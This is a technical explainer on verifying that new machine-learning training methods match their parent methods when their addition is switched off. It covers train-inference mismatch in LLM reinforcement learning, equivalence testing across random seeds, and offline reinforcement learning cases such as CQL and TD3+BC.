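Bypass uses the correct sampling probabilities, but it improves the policy in the training engine, and the inference engine may not improve with it. The researchers tested this by checking whether each update moved the tokens' probabilities in the intended direction. In the first ten steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can easily lower another's.

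Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, describe the same problem with a simple identity. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J(\mu)$ be the average rewards in the training and inference engines, with a prime for the values after an update. Then

$$J(\mu')-J(\mu)=\big[J(\mu')-J(\pi')\big]+\big[J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big]+\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big].$$

When the engines agree, the first and last brackets are zero and only the ordinary improvement remains. Otherwise, the training engine's score could rise from 60 to 62 while the inference engine's falls from 60 to 59. Liang and colleagues therefore estimate the gap after each update and undo updates that seem to make the inference engine worse. Their method gave the best average results on two small models when the inference engine used low-precision numbers.

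Companies have also seen the problem in larger runs. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 between the engines. Clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with identical engines had no clipped tokens and stayed stable.

Higher precision in one engine does not necessarily help. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a mismatch in which the training engine used 32-bit numbers and the inference engine used 16-bit ones. vLLM's developers instead made two engines identical by importing the same operations into both (*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*). Their demonstration alternated between sampling and training on one machine, which is uncommon in large runs.

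### Corrections for the mismatch

Most teams keep the faster engine and correct for the mismatch afterwards, usually with *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's loss by $k$. If the inference engine chooses a token a third as often as the training engine would, the token's loss is tripled. This removes the bias in the choice of each token, but a few very large values of $k$ can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for a mixture-of-experts model they measured, the bound on the gradient's squared error was over twenty times as large with the exact correction as with no correction.

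Several methods therefore limit the weight. The table shows what each method does when the engines agree and when a token has $p=0.6$ and $q=0.2$, which gives $k=3$.

| Correction | Weight on the token's loss | Engines agree ($k=1$) | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact importance sampling | $k$ | 1 | 3 |
| Truncated importance sampling, cap of 2 | $\min(k,2)$ | 1 | 2 |
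| IcePop, range of 0.5 to 2 | $k$ inside the range, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Calibrated importance sampling, $\lambda=1$ | $\min(k,\,1+\lambda(1-p))$ | 1 | 1.4 |

All four corrections match the parent when the engines agree, so telling them apart requires a case where the engines differ, such as the token with $k=3$. None of them has an obvious off setting. Raising the cap on truncated importance sampling to infinity gives exact importance sampling, not the uncorrected parent. Setting $\lambda=0$ in Yu and colleagues' own method, the calibrated version, gives $\min(k,1)$, which still reduces the weight of every token with $k$ below 1. To recover the parent, a programmer has to replace the weight with 1.

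The calibrated method's correction can also do damage when the engines almost agree. When $p$ is close to 1, the cap is too, and rounding alone can push $k$ above it. The method then cuts off rounding errors above 1 but leaves those below. Yu and colleagues found that this reduced average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%, and they prevented it by setting a minimum distance between the cap and 1.

Limiting the weights has another side effect. Adding the same number to every reward should not change the average gradient, and with exact importance sampling it doesn't. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this stops being true once a method truncates, masks or clips the ratio. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the training engine and 0.2 and 0.8 in the inference engine. With a cap of 2, adding 10 to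 both rewards shifts the average gradient for the first token's raw output by

$$10\,\big[0.2\times 2\times 0.4-0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6\big]=-0.8 .$$

With exact weights, the first 2 becomes a 3 and the shift is zero. The shift is also zero if the engines agree. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers, as GRPO does, cancels the added number, but Han and Hu show that some bias generally remains when the weights apply to single tokens.

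Another kind of correction discards whole answers. The VeXact paper tests rules that add up $K_3(x)=x-1-\log x$ over an answer's tokens and reject any answer whose total exceeds 0.001. $K_3$ is zero at $x=1$ and positive everywhere else. One rule uses $x=k$, so it rejects nothing when the engines agree. Another uses the bypass ratio, $x=\pi_\theta/q$. When the engines agree, this is the ordinary PPO ratio, which moves away from 1 after the first update. By the printed formula, a 5% rise in one token's probability adds 0.0012, enough to reject the answer. This rule fails the reduction check because it still discards answers when there is no mismatch to correct.

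It also gave lower rewards than the rule that uses $k$. The ByteDance researchers' explanation is that the bypass ratio measures how far the policy has moved, which PPO's clipping already limits. Combining the rule that uses $k$ with truncated importance sampling came closest to the results with VeXact. The two work well together because some mismatches affect single tokens and others build up over a whole answer. But the combination throws away some useful answers, and the researchers tested it only on mathematics.

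### Mismatch or learning rate?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is an optimization problem, not just a rounding one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch, so the ratio should have been 1 throughout. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same engines and rounding. A fixed rounding error would not depend on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights to regions where the network amplifies small numerical differences.

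They also tried the usual remedies. Of the importance-sampling corrections, only token-level truncation prevented the collapse. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than the usual one, did not, though other researchers have reported that it helps.

The paper's own remedy lowers the learning rate when training seems likely to collapse. In both of the paper's models, the average answer suddenly became about three times as long early in training. The paper proves that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length makes this limit nine times as high. The remedy halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before answers lengthen. For the 4B model, answers lengthened around step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented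 the collapse, while an interval of 250 only delayed it. The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models, so it may not apply to others.

These results are compatible with those from VeXact. The ByteDance researchers changed only the engine, Zhang and colleagues changed only the learning rate, and either change prevented a collapse. The mismatch may start the instability, and large updates may amplify it. Running both engines at both learning rates would show how engine and learning rate interact.

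This interaction could make a safety method's addition look better than it is. A strong penalty on uncertain rewards may shrink the updates, as a lower learning rate does, and so prevent a collapse that the mismatch would cause in the parent. The new method would then outperform its parent even if the reward model had no errors. Repeating the comparison with identical engines, or with a lower learning rate for the parent, would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the collapse.

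## Comparing training runs with the addition off

Tests on a saved batch can show that two programs do the same calculation, but they cover only a few training steps. They also can't help when the parent's code runs in a different library, or in the trivial case, where the addition stays on. In those cases, researchers have to train several systems with each method and compare their scores. The scores vary between runs even if only the random seed changes. The usual statistical tests are designed to detect differences, so they cannot establish a match.

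### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in random seed have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a researcher trains five systems with each method. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, the two averages must be about 7.3 points apart to differ significantly. If the new method with its addition off is 5 points worse than its parent, the test will miss this about 70% of the time, and more often with fewer seeds. It is therefore a mistake to read "no significant difference" as evidence that the methods match. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this misreading among the most widespread in science.

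Ordinary statistical tests can also show a significant difference between runs of the same method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot with identical settings but different seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, they found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

### Two one-sided tests

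An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two methods differ by at least the margin $\delta$. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the new method is worse by $\delta$ or more and one for whether it is better by $\delta$ or more. The methods count as equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

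The procedure comes from drug regulation, where a generic drug has to keep the 90% interval for its ratio to the original between 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, introduced it to psychologists with a spreadsheet and free software. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, adapted it to training runs. For a reduction check, the steps are:

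1. Fix the margin before the runs.
2. Choose the measures, including at least one of behaviour.
3. Calculate the number of seeds from the margin and the spread between runs.
4. Run both methods with the same data and settings, and keep every run, including failures.
5. Report the 90% interval next to the margin, so that readers who want a stricter margin can apply their own.

For the third step, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs. If the methods are truly equal, the number of seeds per method that gives an 80% chance of establishing the match is about

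$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\approx 17\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2 .$$

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 1.282 to a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% in total. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a margin of 3, the formula gives 48 seeds per method, or 96 runs total.

| Seeds per method | 90% interval reaches | Averages must be within | Chance of establishing a match |
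|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 points either way | impossible | under 1% |
| 12 | 3.5 | impossible | 2% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 0.6 points | 30% |
| 48 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 99% |

With five seeds each, the interval is usually wider than the margin even if the two averages are identical. The first two rows show a small chance of success because the runs sometimes happen to fall close together.

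The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the two methods don't differ at all. If the new method is really 1 point worse, well within the margin, 48 seeds will establish the match only 61% of the time, and an 80% chance requires 78 seeds. Halving the margin quadruples the number of seeds the formula gives.

Knopov and Shvai started from one of Knopov's own comparisons, which had failed to show that two ways of training an image model matched. Their average detection scores were 0.702 and 0.708, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and differences within 0.01 counted as a match. With two runs of each method, the 90% interval for the difference went from $-0.032$ to 0.043. Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs each gave about a 3% chance of establishing a match, and that 12 runs each would have been needed even if the methods were equal.

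### How much do runs vary?

The spread between runs varies greatly between projects. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, all from the same fine-tuned starting point. For a margin of 3, the formula would give only two seeds, but Knopov and Shvai found it unreliable below five seeds and advise using at least five.

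Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model of similar size to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that standard deviation, a margin of 3 points would require 37 seeds per method. But because there were only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds required could be anywhere from 11 to about 1,500 per method.

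A pilot of four to six runs per method gives a better but still risky estimate. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs per side, used its standard deviation to calculate the number of runs needed, and then drew fresh runs for the test. This established the match in only 60 to 66% of trials instead of the intended 80%, because most pilots underestimated the spread. Using the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance raised the rate to between 78 and 80%. If a pilot of five runs per method has a standard deviation of 5 points, this safer rule requires 83 seeds per method instead of 48.

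Rare failures are harder to plan for. Suppose the new method's scores usually vary by only 1 point, but one run in ten collapses and loses 40 points. Its average is then 4 points below its parent's, which is outside the margin. But there is a 59% chance that a set of five runs contains no collapse, in which case the method would almost always pass. Researchers should therefore separately compare how often each method's runs collapse.

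### Paired seeds

Giving both methods the same seeds can reduce the number of runs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores from the same seed, and both methods have the same spread, the variance of the average difference falls from $2\sigma^2/n$ to

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

In the example with a standard deviation of 5 and a margin of 3, a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs would reduce the number needed from 48 runs per method to about seven pairs. This reduction depends on analyzing the differences within pairs.

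*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured correlations between runs that shared a seed in a simulated economy, where a government learned its tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. They were probably this high because the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles on, and the basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime.

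Sharing seeds can also reduce the variation in differences between methods when training language models. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with its parent, GRPO, on three shared seeds. On the smaller of two models, the new method scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than GRPO. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with about 0.76 expected for independent runs with the reported spreads.

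Pairing runs by seed does not always help. When Knopov and Shvai compared two optimizers on ten shared seeds, the correlation between the optimizers' results was $-0.23$, so a new experiment would need 18 runs per method if paired but only 14 if independent. With ten pairs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but pairing clearly did not greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

Two programs given the same seed may still make different random choices. A program that creates five reward models draws more random numbers at the start than a program that creates one, which changes every later draw and may change the order of the training data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends seeding every source of variation, so that both methods can share each one. If the two programs share every random draw and round numbers in the same way, switching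 the addition off should make each pair of runs identical, so a single pair can reveal an error that 48 independent runs might miss.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. Knopov and Shvai chose 0.01 because a smaller gain would not have justified the extra work of adopting the new training method. In a reduction check, the margin also has to be small compared with the gain claimed for the addition. If the claimed gain is 6 points and the margin is 3, up to half of the gain could still come from something else.

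Some researchers base the margin on measurements instead. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe on ten models using a margin of 0.03, twice a measured tolerance of 0.015. A measured tolerance is less arbitrary than a round number, but if it reflects noise, a noisier experiment gets a wider margin and passes more easily.

The difference between two independent runs of the parent is a natural yardstick, but its use also depends on how many runs are being compared. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs differ by 5.6 points on average, almost twice the margin in the example. A gap of that size between two single runs is little evidence of a mismatch, but between two averages of 48 runs each it is strong evidence.

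### A yardstick from two runs of the parent

The yardstick is more useful for comparing behaviour, where nobody knows in advance what size of difference matters. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) used it to test DLC, a method that corrects for outdated weights. In the main experiments, the inference engine kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps while the training engine continued to update its own. DLC reweights the tokens to correct for this difference, and copies the new weights to the inference engine when the correction becomes unreliable. It aims to match ordinary training, in which the inference engine gets new weights after every step.

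The comparison used two small Qwen3 models trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, with three runs of each method. It measured each trained model's KL divergence from an ordinarily trained one on a fixed set of text beginnings. The average was then divided by the average KL divergence between two independent ordinary runs. A result of 1 means the new method's model is as far from an ordinary run as another ordinary run would be.

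| Method, after 40 steps | 0.6B model: KL ratio | Accuracy | 1.7B model: KL ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| DLC | 1.9 | 31.7% | 0.6 | 51.9% |
| Importance sampling | 4.5 | 20.9% | 115 | 0.5% |
| Score centering | 31.7 | 12.2% | 7.6 | 15.9% |

On both models, the KL divergence between DLC and its parent was at most twice that between parent runs, and DLC was far closer to ordinary training than the two older corrections were. But on the smaller model its accuracy was still about 15 points lower, so few people would say it matched.

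The measure also missed some collapses. In a version of DLC that never refreshed the weights, two of three runs on the 1.7B model ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model, yet their KL ratio stayed near 1. This happened because the text beginnings came from the initial model, which rarely writes the kinds of text where the damage occurred. Li and colleagues detected the damage by measuring the KL divergence from the initial model on the trained models' own answers. About 90% of that divergence came from tokens to which the initial model assigned very low probabilities, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

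Even the "within twice" claim depends on the averaging rule. Suppose two runs of a new method are each at a distance of 2 from the parent, and the matching parent-to-parent distances are 1 and 4. Dividing the averages gives 0.8, while averaging the two ratios gives 1.25. For DLC on the 0.6B model, the first calculation gives 1.9 and the second 2.7. On an 8B model, a single run reached 3.1 by the first calculation. Anyone who uses this comparison should therefore choose the multiple and the averaging rule before the runs.

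Li and colleagues also checked the reduction mathematically. When the weights are up to date, their formula becomes score centering, so they did not run DLC in that case. This is reasonable for checking the theory, but running a few training steps with up-to-date weights would have tested the code as well.

### Equal tuning and equal computing

Giving the parent as much tuning as the new method can greatly reduce a reported gain. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave DPO and seven related methods the same hyperparameter search, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Many of the advantages over DPO reported in earlier papers disappeared. On a summarization task, seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93% of comparisons.

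The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. Its original version has no $\beta$, which is the same as setting $\beta=1$, and at that setting it won only about 44%. A new method could appear to beat ASFT by more than 40 points because nobody had tuned ASFT. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) gives a similar case from software engineering, where an automatically tuned program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable one. In offline reinforcement learning, some papers did not list all their changes.

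Unequal tuning also gives one method more chances at a lucky score. Suppose every setting is equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 24 trials will be about 9.7 points above the average, and the best of four about 5.1. A new method with 24 trials would then seem about 4.6 points better than a parent with four. Running each method's chosen setting again with new seeds removes this false advantage but keeps any real benefit of the longer search.

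The comparison should also account for compute. An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one model of the same size. If the parent is the mean of five models, both methods need this extra compute. If the parent is a single model, a fair comparison lets it use the same total compute for a larger network or a longer search. Runs with the same number of training steps can also take different amounts of time. On the 1.7B model, DLC took 113 seconds per step and ordinary training took 50, so ordinary training could have done about 90 steps in the time DLC took for 40. Li and colleagues trace 19 of DLC's 113 seconds to an unnecessary calculation, so removing it would narrow the gap.

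### Averages, worst cases and behaviour

An average over several tests can hide differences that cancel out. In Knopov's comparison, the new training method was 0.006 better on average over five sets of images, but 0.028 better on one set and 0.012 worse on another. Both differences exceed the margin of 0.01. For a safety method, the set where it does worse may be the one that matters. Researchers can claim a match on every test only if each test passes separately, and showing that usually takes more seeds than showing a match on the average.

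Someone who will deploy a single system cares about how bad an unlucky run can be, so a comparison should include a low percentile of the scores or the share of runs below an acceptable score. The worst run's score is a poor measure because it tends to fall as the number of runs grows.

Two methods can have the same score and still behave differently. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method for shortening a model's reasoning with its parent, GRPO, using three seeds each. On a 7B model the average accuracies were 69.0% and 68.7%, and the reported spreads give a 90% interval for the difference of roughly $-0.5$ to 1.1 points, which would pass with a margin of 3 points. But the new method's answers were 27% shorter on the 7B model and 49% shorter on a 3B model. The shortening is intended here, but if it appeared with the addition switched off, it would reveal an error that comparing accuracies would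 miss.

Some behaviours can also be easier to compare than accuracy. In the three Greek runs, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while every model reasoned in Greek and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers that left out the requested final line was less steady, ranging from 3% to 41%. Runs of the parent alone can show which measures are steady enough to use.

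### When 48 large runs are too expensive

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest difference in accuracy and about 40 to detect a difference half that size. They could not run even 11, and most teams that train large models can't either.

The alternative that needs the least compute is to compare the loss and gradient on single batches with the large model, where the two methods should match exactly up to rounding. If the two calculations are not supposed to be identical, their difference can again be compared with the parent's own variation. Li and colleagues measured how far each correction's gradient was from the ordinary gradient on the same batch, and compared this with the difference between two independent ordinary gradients. For importance sampling on the 0.6B model, the difference stayed within this noise throughout,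 yet the model's accuracy after 40 steps was less than half that of ordinary training. This comparison can't replace full runs, because a bias too small to see in one batch can add up when every step pushes in the same direction.

Researchers can do the full runs on a smaller model. If the compute for a run is proportional to the model's size, 96 runs of a model a hundredth as large use about as much compute as one large run. The smaller runs test the whole program, including the optimizer and the schedule, but they can miss faults that matter only in larger models, such as the difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam.

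Shorter runs save money too, but they can end before a problem appears. After ten steps on the 0.6B model, score centering had a KL ratio of 0.7, which means it was closer to ordinary training than a second ordinary run was, but by step 40 the ratio had risen to 31.7.

A few runs of the large model are still useful if the researchers report which differences they can rule out. With three runs per method, a standard deviation of 5 points and an observed difference of 1 point, the 90% interval for the difference between the methods is about $-7.7$ to $9.7$ points. This excludes a difference of 10 points but not one of 5.

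## Conservative offline reinforcement learning: tracing gains to unlisted changes

When a new method scores differently from its parent with the addition switched off, researchers need to find out why. The best-documented cases come from offline reinforcement learning, where several teams removed the changes introduced by well-known methods and found that much of the improvement depended on something other than the addition.

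### Conservative Q-learning and its parent

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built their method, CQL, on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains two networks. The *critic* estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and the *actor* is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. An entropy term rewards the actor for varying its actions. CQL adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

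$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The logarithm smoothly approximates the largest estimate. Suppose the critic rates three actions at 1, 1 and 5, and the data contain only the first. The logarithm is 5.04, so the bracket is 4.04. Training then lowers the estimate of 5, which has no support in the data, and raises the estimate for the recorded action. If the data contained only the third action, the bracket would be 0.04.

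Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only the squared error, which SAC uses to train its critic, so CQL should reduce to SAC. Kumar and colleagues wrote that CQL needs only 20 more lines of code.

In most of their robot experiments, though, the program adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, raising it while the bracket exceeds a threshold and lowering it towards zero otherwise. As with the self-adjusting impact penalty, a programmer has to disable this adjustment as well as set $\alpha=0$. With a low threshold, $\alpha$ sometimes climbed into the millions and the value estimates fell to around minus a million.

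The trivial case for CQL is plentiful data on every action, and there the penalty still has an effect. If the critic is a simple table with one entry for each state and action, the loss is lowest at

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\Big),\qquad \mu(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the action's share of the recorded choices. The number of recordings does not appear. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data and have true values of 10.2 and 0. With $\alpha=5$, a value that Kumar and colleagues also tried, CQL estimates them at 6.2 and 4.0, whether the data hold a hundred recordings or a billion. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of recordings. With 1,000 recordings of each action, its estimates would be within 0.003 of the true values.

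CQL's penalty can lower scores when the data is varied. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested SAC and a tuned version of CQL on six tasks whose data came from another agent's whole learning history, including its early mistakes. SAC scored a total of 3,094 and the tuned CQL 1,618. On nine locomotion tasks whose data came mostly from one or two fixed policies, SAC scored 90 and the tuned CQL 732.

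### What else had changed

Across 15 datasets of robot tasks, Kumar and colleagues reported average scores of 3 for SAC and 66 for CQL, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The SAC scores came from an earlier benchmark, not from running CQL's own program with $\alpha=0$. A reader would still naturally credit the penalty with nearly all of the difference, because the paper says that CQL kept SAC's default settings except for a lower learning rate for the actor.

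A year later, *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) listed what CQL and Fisher-BRC had each changed in SAC. Fisher-BRC is a newer method that first trains a model of which actions the data contain, then has the critic learn a correction to that model.

| | CQL | Fisher-BRC |
|---|---|---|
| The addition | Penalty on high estimates for unrecorded actions | Model of the recorded actions, plus a penalty on the gradient of the correction |
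| Network | Three hidden layers instead of two | Three hidden layers instead of two |
| Entropy term in the critic's target | Removed | Removed |
| Other changes | Lower learning rate for the actor; 40,000 steps of imitation at the start; best of 10 sampled actions at test time | A bonus of 5 added to every reward |

A careful reader could have found one of these changes in CQL's formulas, since the printed target has no entropy term. The others look like minor implementation details but can change what the policy does. When the agent takes the best of ten sampled actions at test time, the critic, which already shaped the policy during training, also helps choose the action. The reward bonus in Fisher-BRC matters on tasks that end when the robot falls over, because it rewards staying upright. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that never falls collects a discounted bonus of 500, while one that falls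 after 50 steps collects about 197.

Fujimoto and Gu then removed these implementation changes and kept the additions. Both methods performed significantly worse on many of the tasks. Fujimoto and Gu wrote that this was "not necessarily a death knell", because the same changes might work on new tasks without further tuning. But neither paper mentioned separate data for tuning, so they assumed that the designers had chosen the changes with the test tasks in mind. SAC was also known to work well on these robots when trained by interacting with them, so if it needed several more changes to work offline, the additions alone were not enough.

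Their experiment is close to a reduction check, but it fills a different cell of the table.

| | Other changes absent | Other changes present |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty off | SAC | CQL's program with $\alpha=0$ |
| Penalty on | CQL as simplified by Fujimoto and Gu | CQL as published |

The drop from published to simplified CQL shows that the penalty relies on the other changes. Measuring what those changes achieve without the penalty requires running CQL's program at $\alpha=0$. If that run scored as badly as SAC, the improvement would require both the penalty and the other changes. If it scored as well as published CQL, the penalty would add nothing to the score.

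Reruns of CQL also scored well below its published results. The published scores on the 15 datasets add up to 997, but Fujimoto and Gu got only 764 when they ran the designers' code. On six maze tasks, the published total was 304, but Kang and colleagues got 89, even though they followed the official settings and then searched for better ones.

### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu's alternative was to change as little as possible. They started from TD3, another actor-critic method, whose actor simply maximizes the critic's estimate. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a term that keeps the actor's choice close to the recorded action $a$. BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the data:

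$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average of }|Q|}.$$

The only other change was to rescale each state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on the 15 datasets, against 975 for Fisher-BRC. It trained in 39 minutes, compared with more than two hours for Fisher-BRC and more than four for CQL. Fujimoto and Gu also applied the rescaling to CQL and Fisher-BRC, where it generally made little difference, so it did not give TD3+BC an unfair advantage.

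TD3+BC, the simpler method, also has weaknesses. On a half-and-half mixture of random and expert data for a walking robot, it scored 29, while CQL scored 100. It scored almost zero on the two largest mazes.

The off setting of TD3+BC is easy to get wrong because $\lambda$ multiplies the parent's part of the formula. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves pure imitation. TD3 is the limit as $\lambda$ grows without bound, and a programmer can reach it directly by deleting the squared imitation term and the rescaling of states. The remaining factor $\lambda$ in front of $Q$ will still make the actor's loss differ from TD3's on a saved batch, but this is harmless because Adam largely cancels the factor.

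### Tracing a gap to its causes

Suppose the parent method scores 50, the new program scores 62 with its addition off, and the full method scores 70. Suppose also that there are enough seeds to rule out chance, as an equivalence test would require. The paper would report a 20-point gain, but 12 of those points would come from unlisted changes and 8 from the addition.

To find the source of the 12 points, the programmer can first compare the two programs' code and settings line by line and list the differences, since the papers may leave some out. The programmer can then undo all of them at once, with the addition still off. If the score returns to 50, the list is probably complete. If it only falls to 55, the list is missing a difference, and comparing losses and gradients on a saved batch is a quick way to look for it.

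The authors can find out how much to claim with one more run, which puts only the addition into the parent's original code. Suppose the score rises from 50 to 53. The addition then gives 3 points by itself and 8 on top of the unlisted changes. The unlisted changes give 12 by themselves, so another 5 points appear only when both are present, and these can't be assigned to either one alone. The authors can fairly say that the addition gives between 3 and 8 points, depending on what else is in the program.

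A gap at the off setting can also have an innocent explanation. Zhao, Huang and Yuan (2022), in *DCE*, gave SAC two safeguards, hence the name "double conservative estimates". The critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would choose. The second term is a penalty with weight $\beta$. The other safeguard is $V$, a separate network that learns the value of a state from recorded actions only, so the target never relies on a guess about an unrecorded one. On data from a running robot, the program still beat SAC with $\beta=0$, although it did worse than plain imitation. This was a single run on one dataset.

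Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage over SAC to $V$, which stays on when $\beta$ is zero. $V$ has its own parameter, which moves it from the average value of the recorded actions towards their maximum, but no value of that parameter produces SAC's target, so recovering SAC requires changing the code. The run at $\beta=0$ is still useful because comparing it with the run at the best positive $\beta$ isolates what the penalty contributes on top of $V$.

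Their theory also contains a slip. They state that when the policy's actions are the recorded ones, each update lowers the estimate by $\beta$. Minimizing the loss as printed lowers it by $\beta/2$, because differentiating the square brings in a factor of 2. A check at $\beta=0$ cannot catch this, because the two amounts are equal only there. The code may well be right, since their appendix prints a version of the loss with a factor of one half in front of the square.

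### Gains from settings alone

Changing ordinary settings can improve results as much as a new idea can. Kang and colleagues raised CQL's total on the nine locomotion tasks from a published 698.5 to 731.9 without changing the method. Their version, CQL+, samples 50 actions instead of 10 when it computes the penalty, trains the actor at a third of the learning rate and uses a different activation function. Because the 698.5 is a quoted figure rather than their own run, some of the 33-point gain may come from their new codebase.

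For comparison, CQL's published lead over implicit Q-learning (IQL), a rival that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, was 6 points. Similar changes raised the score of critic-regularized regression, which imitates the recorded actions its critic rates highly, from 525 to 702. That moved it from far behind IQL's 692 to slightly ahead. A paper could have made a small addition to any of these improved versions, given it a new name, and reported an impressive gain.

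Giving two methods identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. Rescaling the rewards lowered CQL's score by 9%, while IQL's score fell by 17% without rescaling, so either choice favours one method when applied to both.

The choice of which score to report can also create a gap between methods. At the end of training, Kang and colleagues had totals of 587 for TD3+BC and 732 for CQL+, a difference of 145 points. The difference fell to 29 points when they used the best score each run reached during training, which gave totals of 738 and 767. Comparing a new method's best scores with its parent's final scores will therefore show a gain even if the programs are identical.

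### Adding changes one by one, or removing them

Once the list of changes is complete, a researcher can test which ones matter by adding each change separately to the parent, or by removing each one separately from the new program. The two methods can produce very different results.

In the earlier example, unlisted changes raise the score from 50 to 62. If there are only two of them, a deeper network and a lower learning rate, the deeper network alone might score 51 and the lower learning rate alone 50. Adding each change separately would then suggest that they are worth 1 point and 0 points, which leaves 11 of the 12 points unexplained. Removing each one separately from the program that scores 62 would suggest that the deeper network is worth 12 points and the lower learning rate 11, or 23 in total. Both sets of numbers are correct. They differ because almost all of the gain requires both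 changes together.

Changes that do the same job produce the opposite pattern. If either change alone raises the score to 62, adding one gains 12 points, but removing one while the other remains loses nothing. A researcher who only removed changes one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

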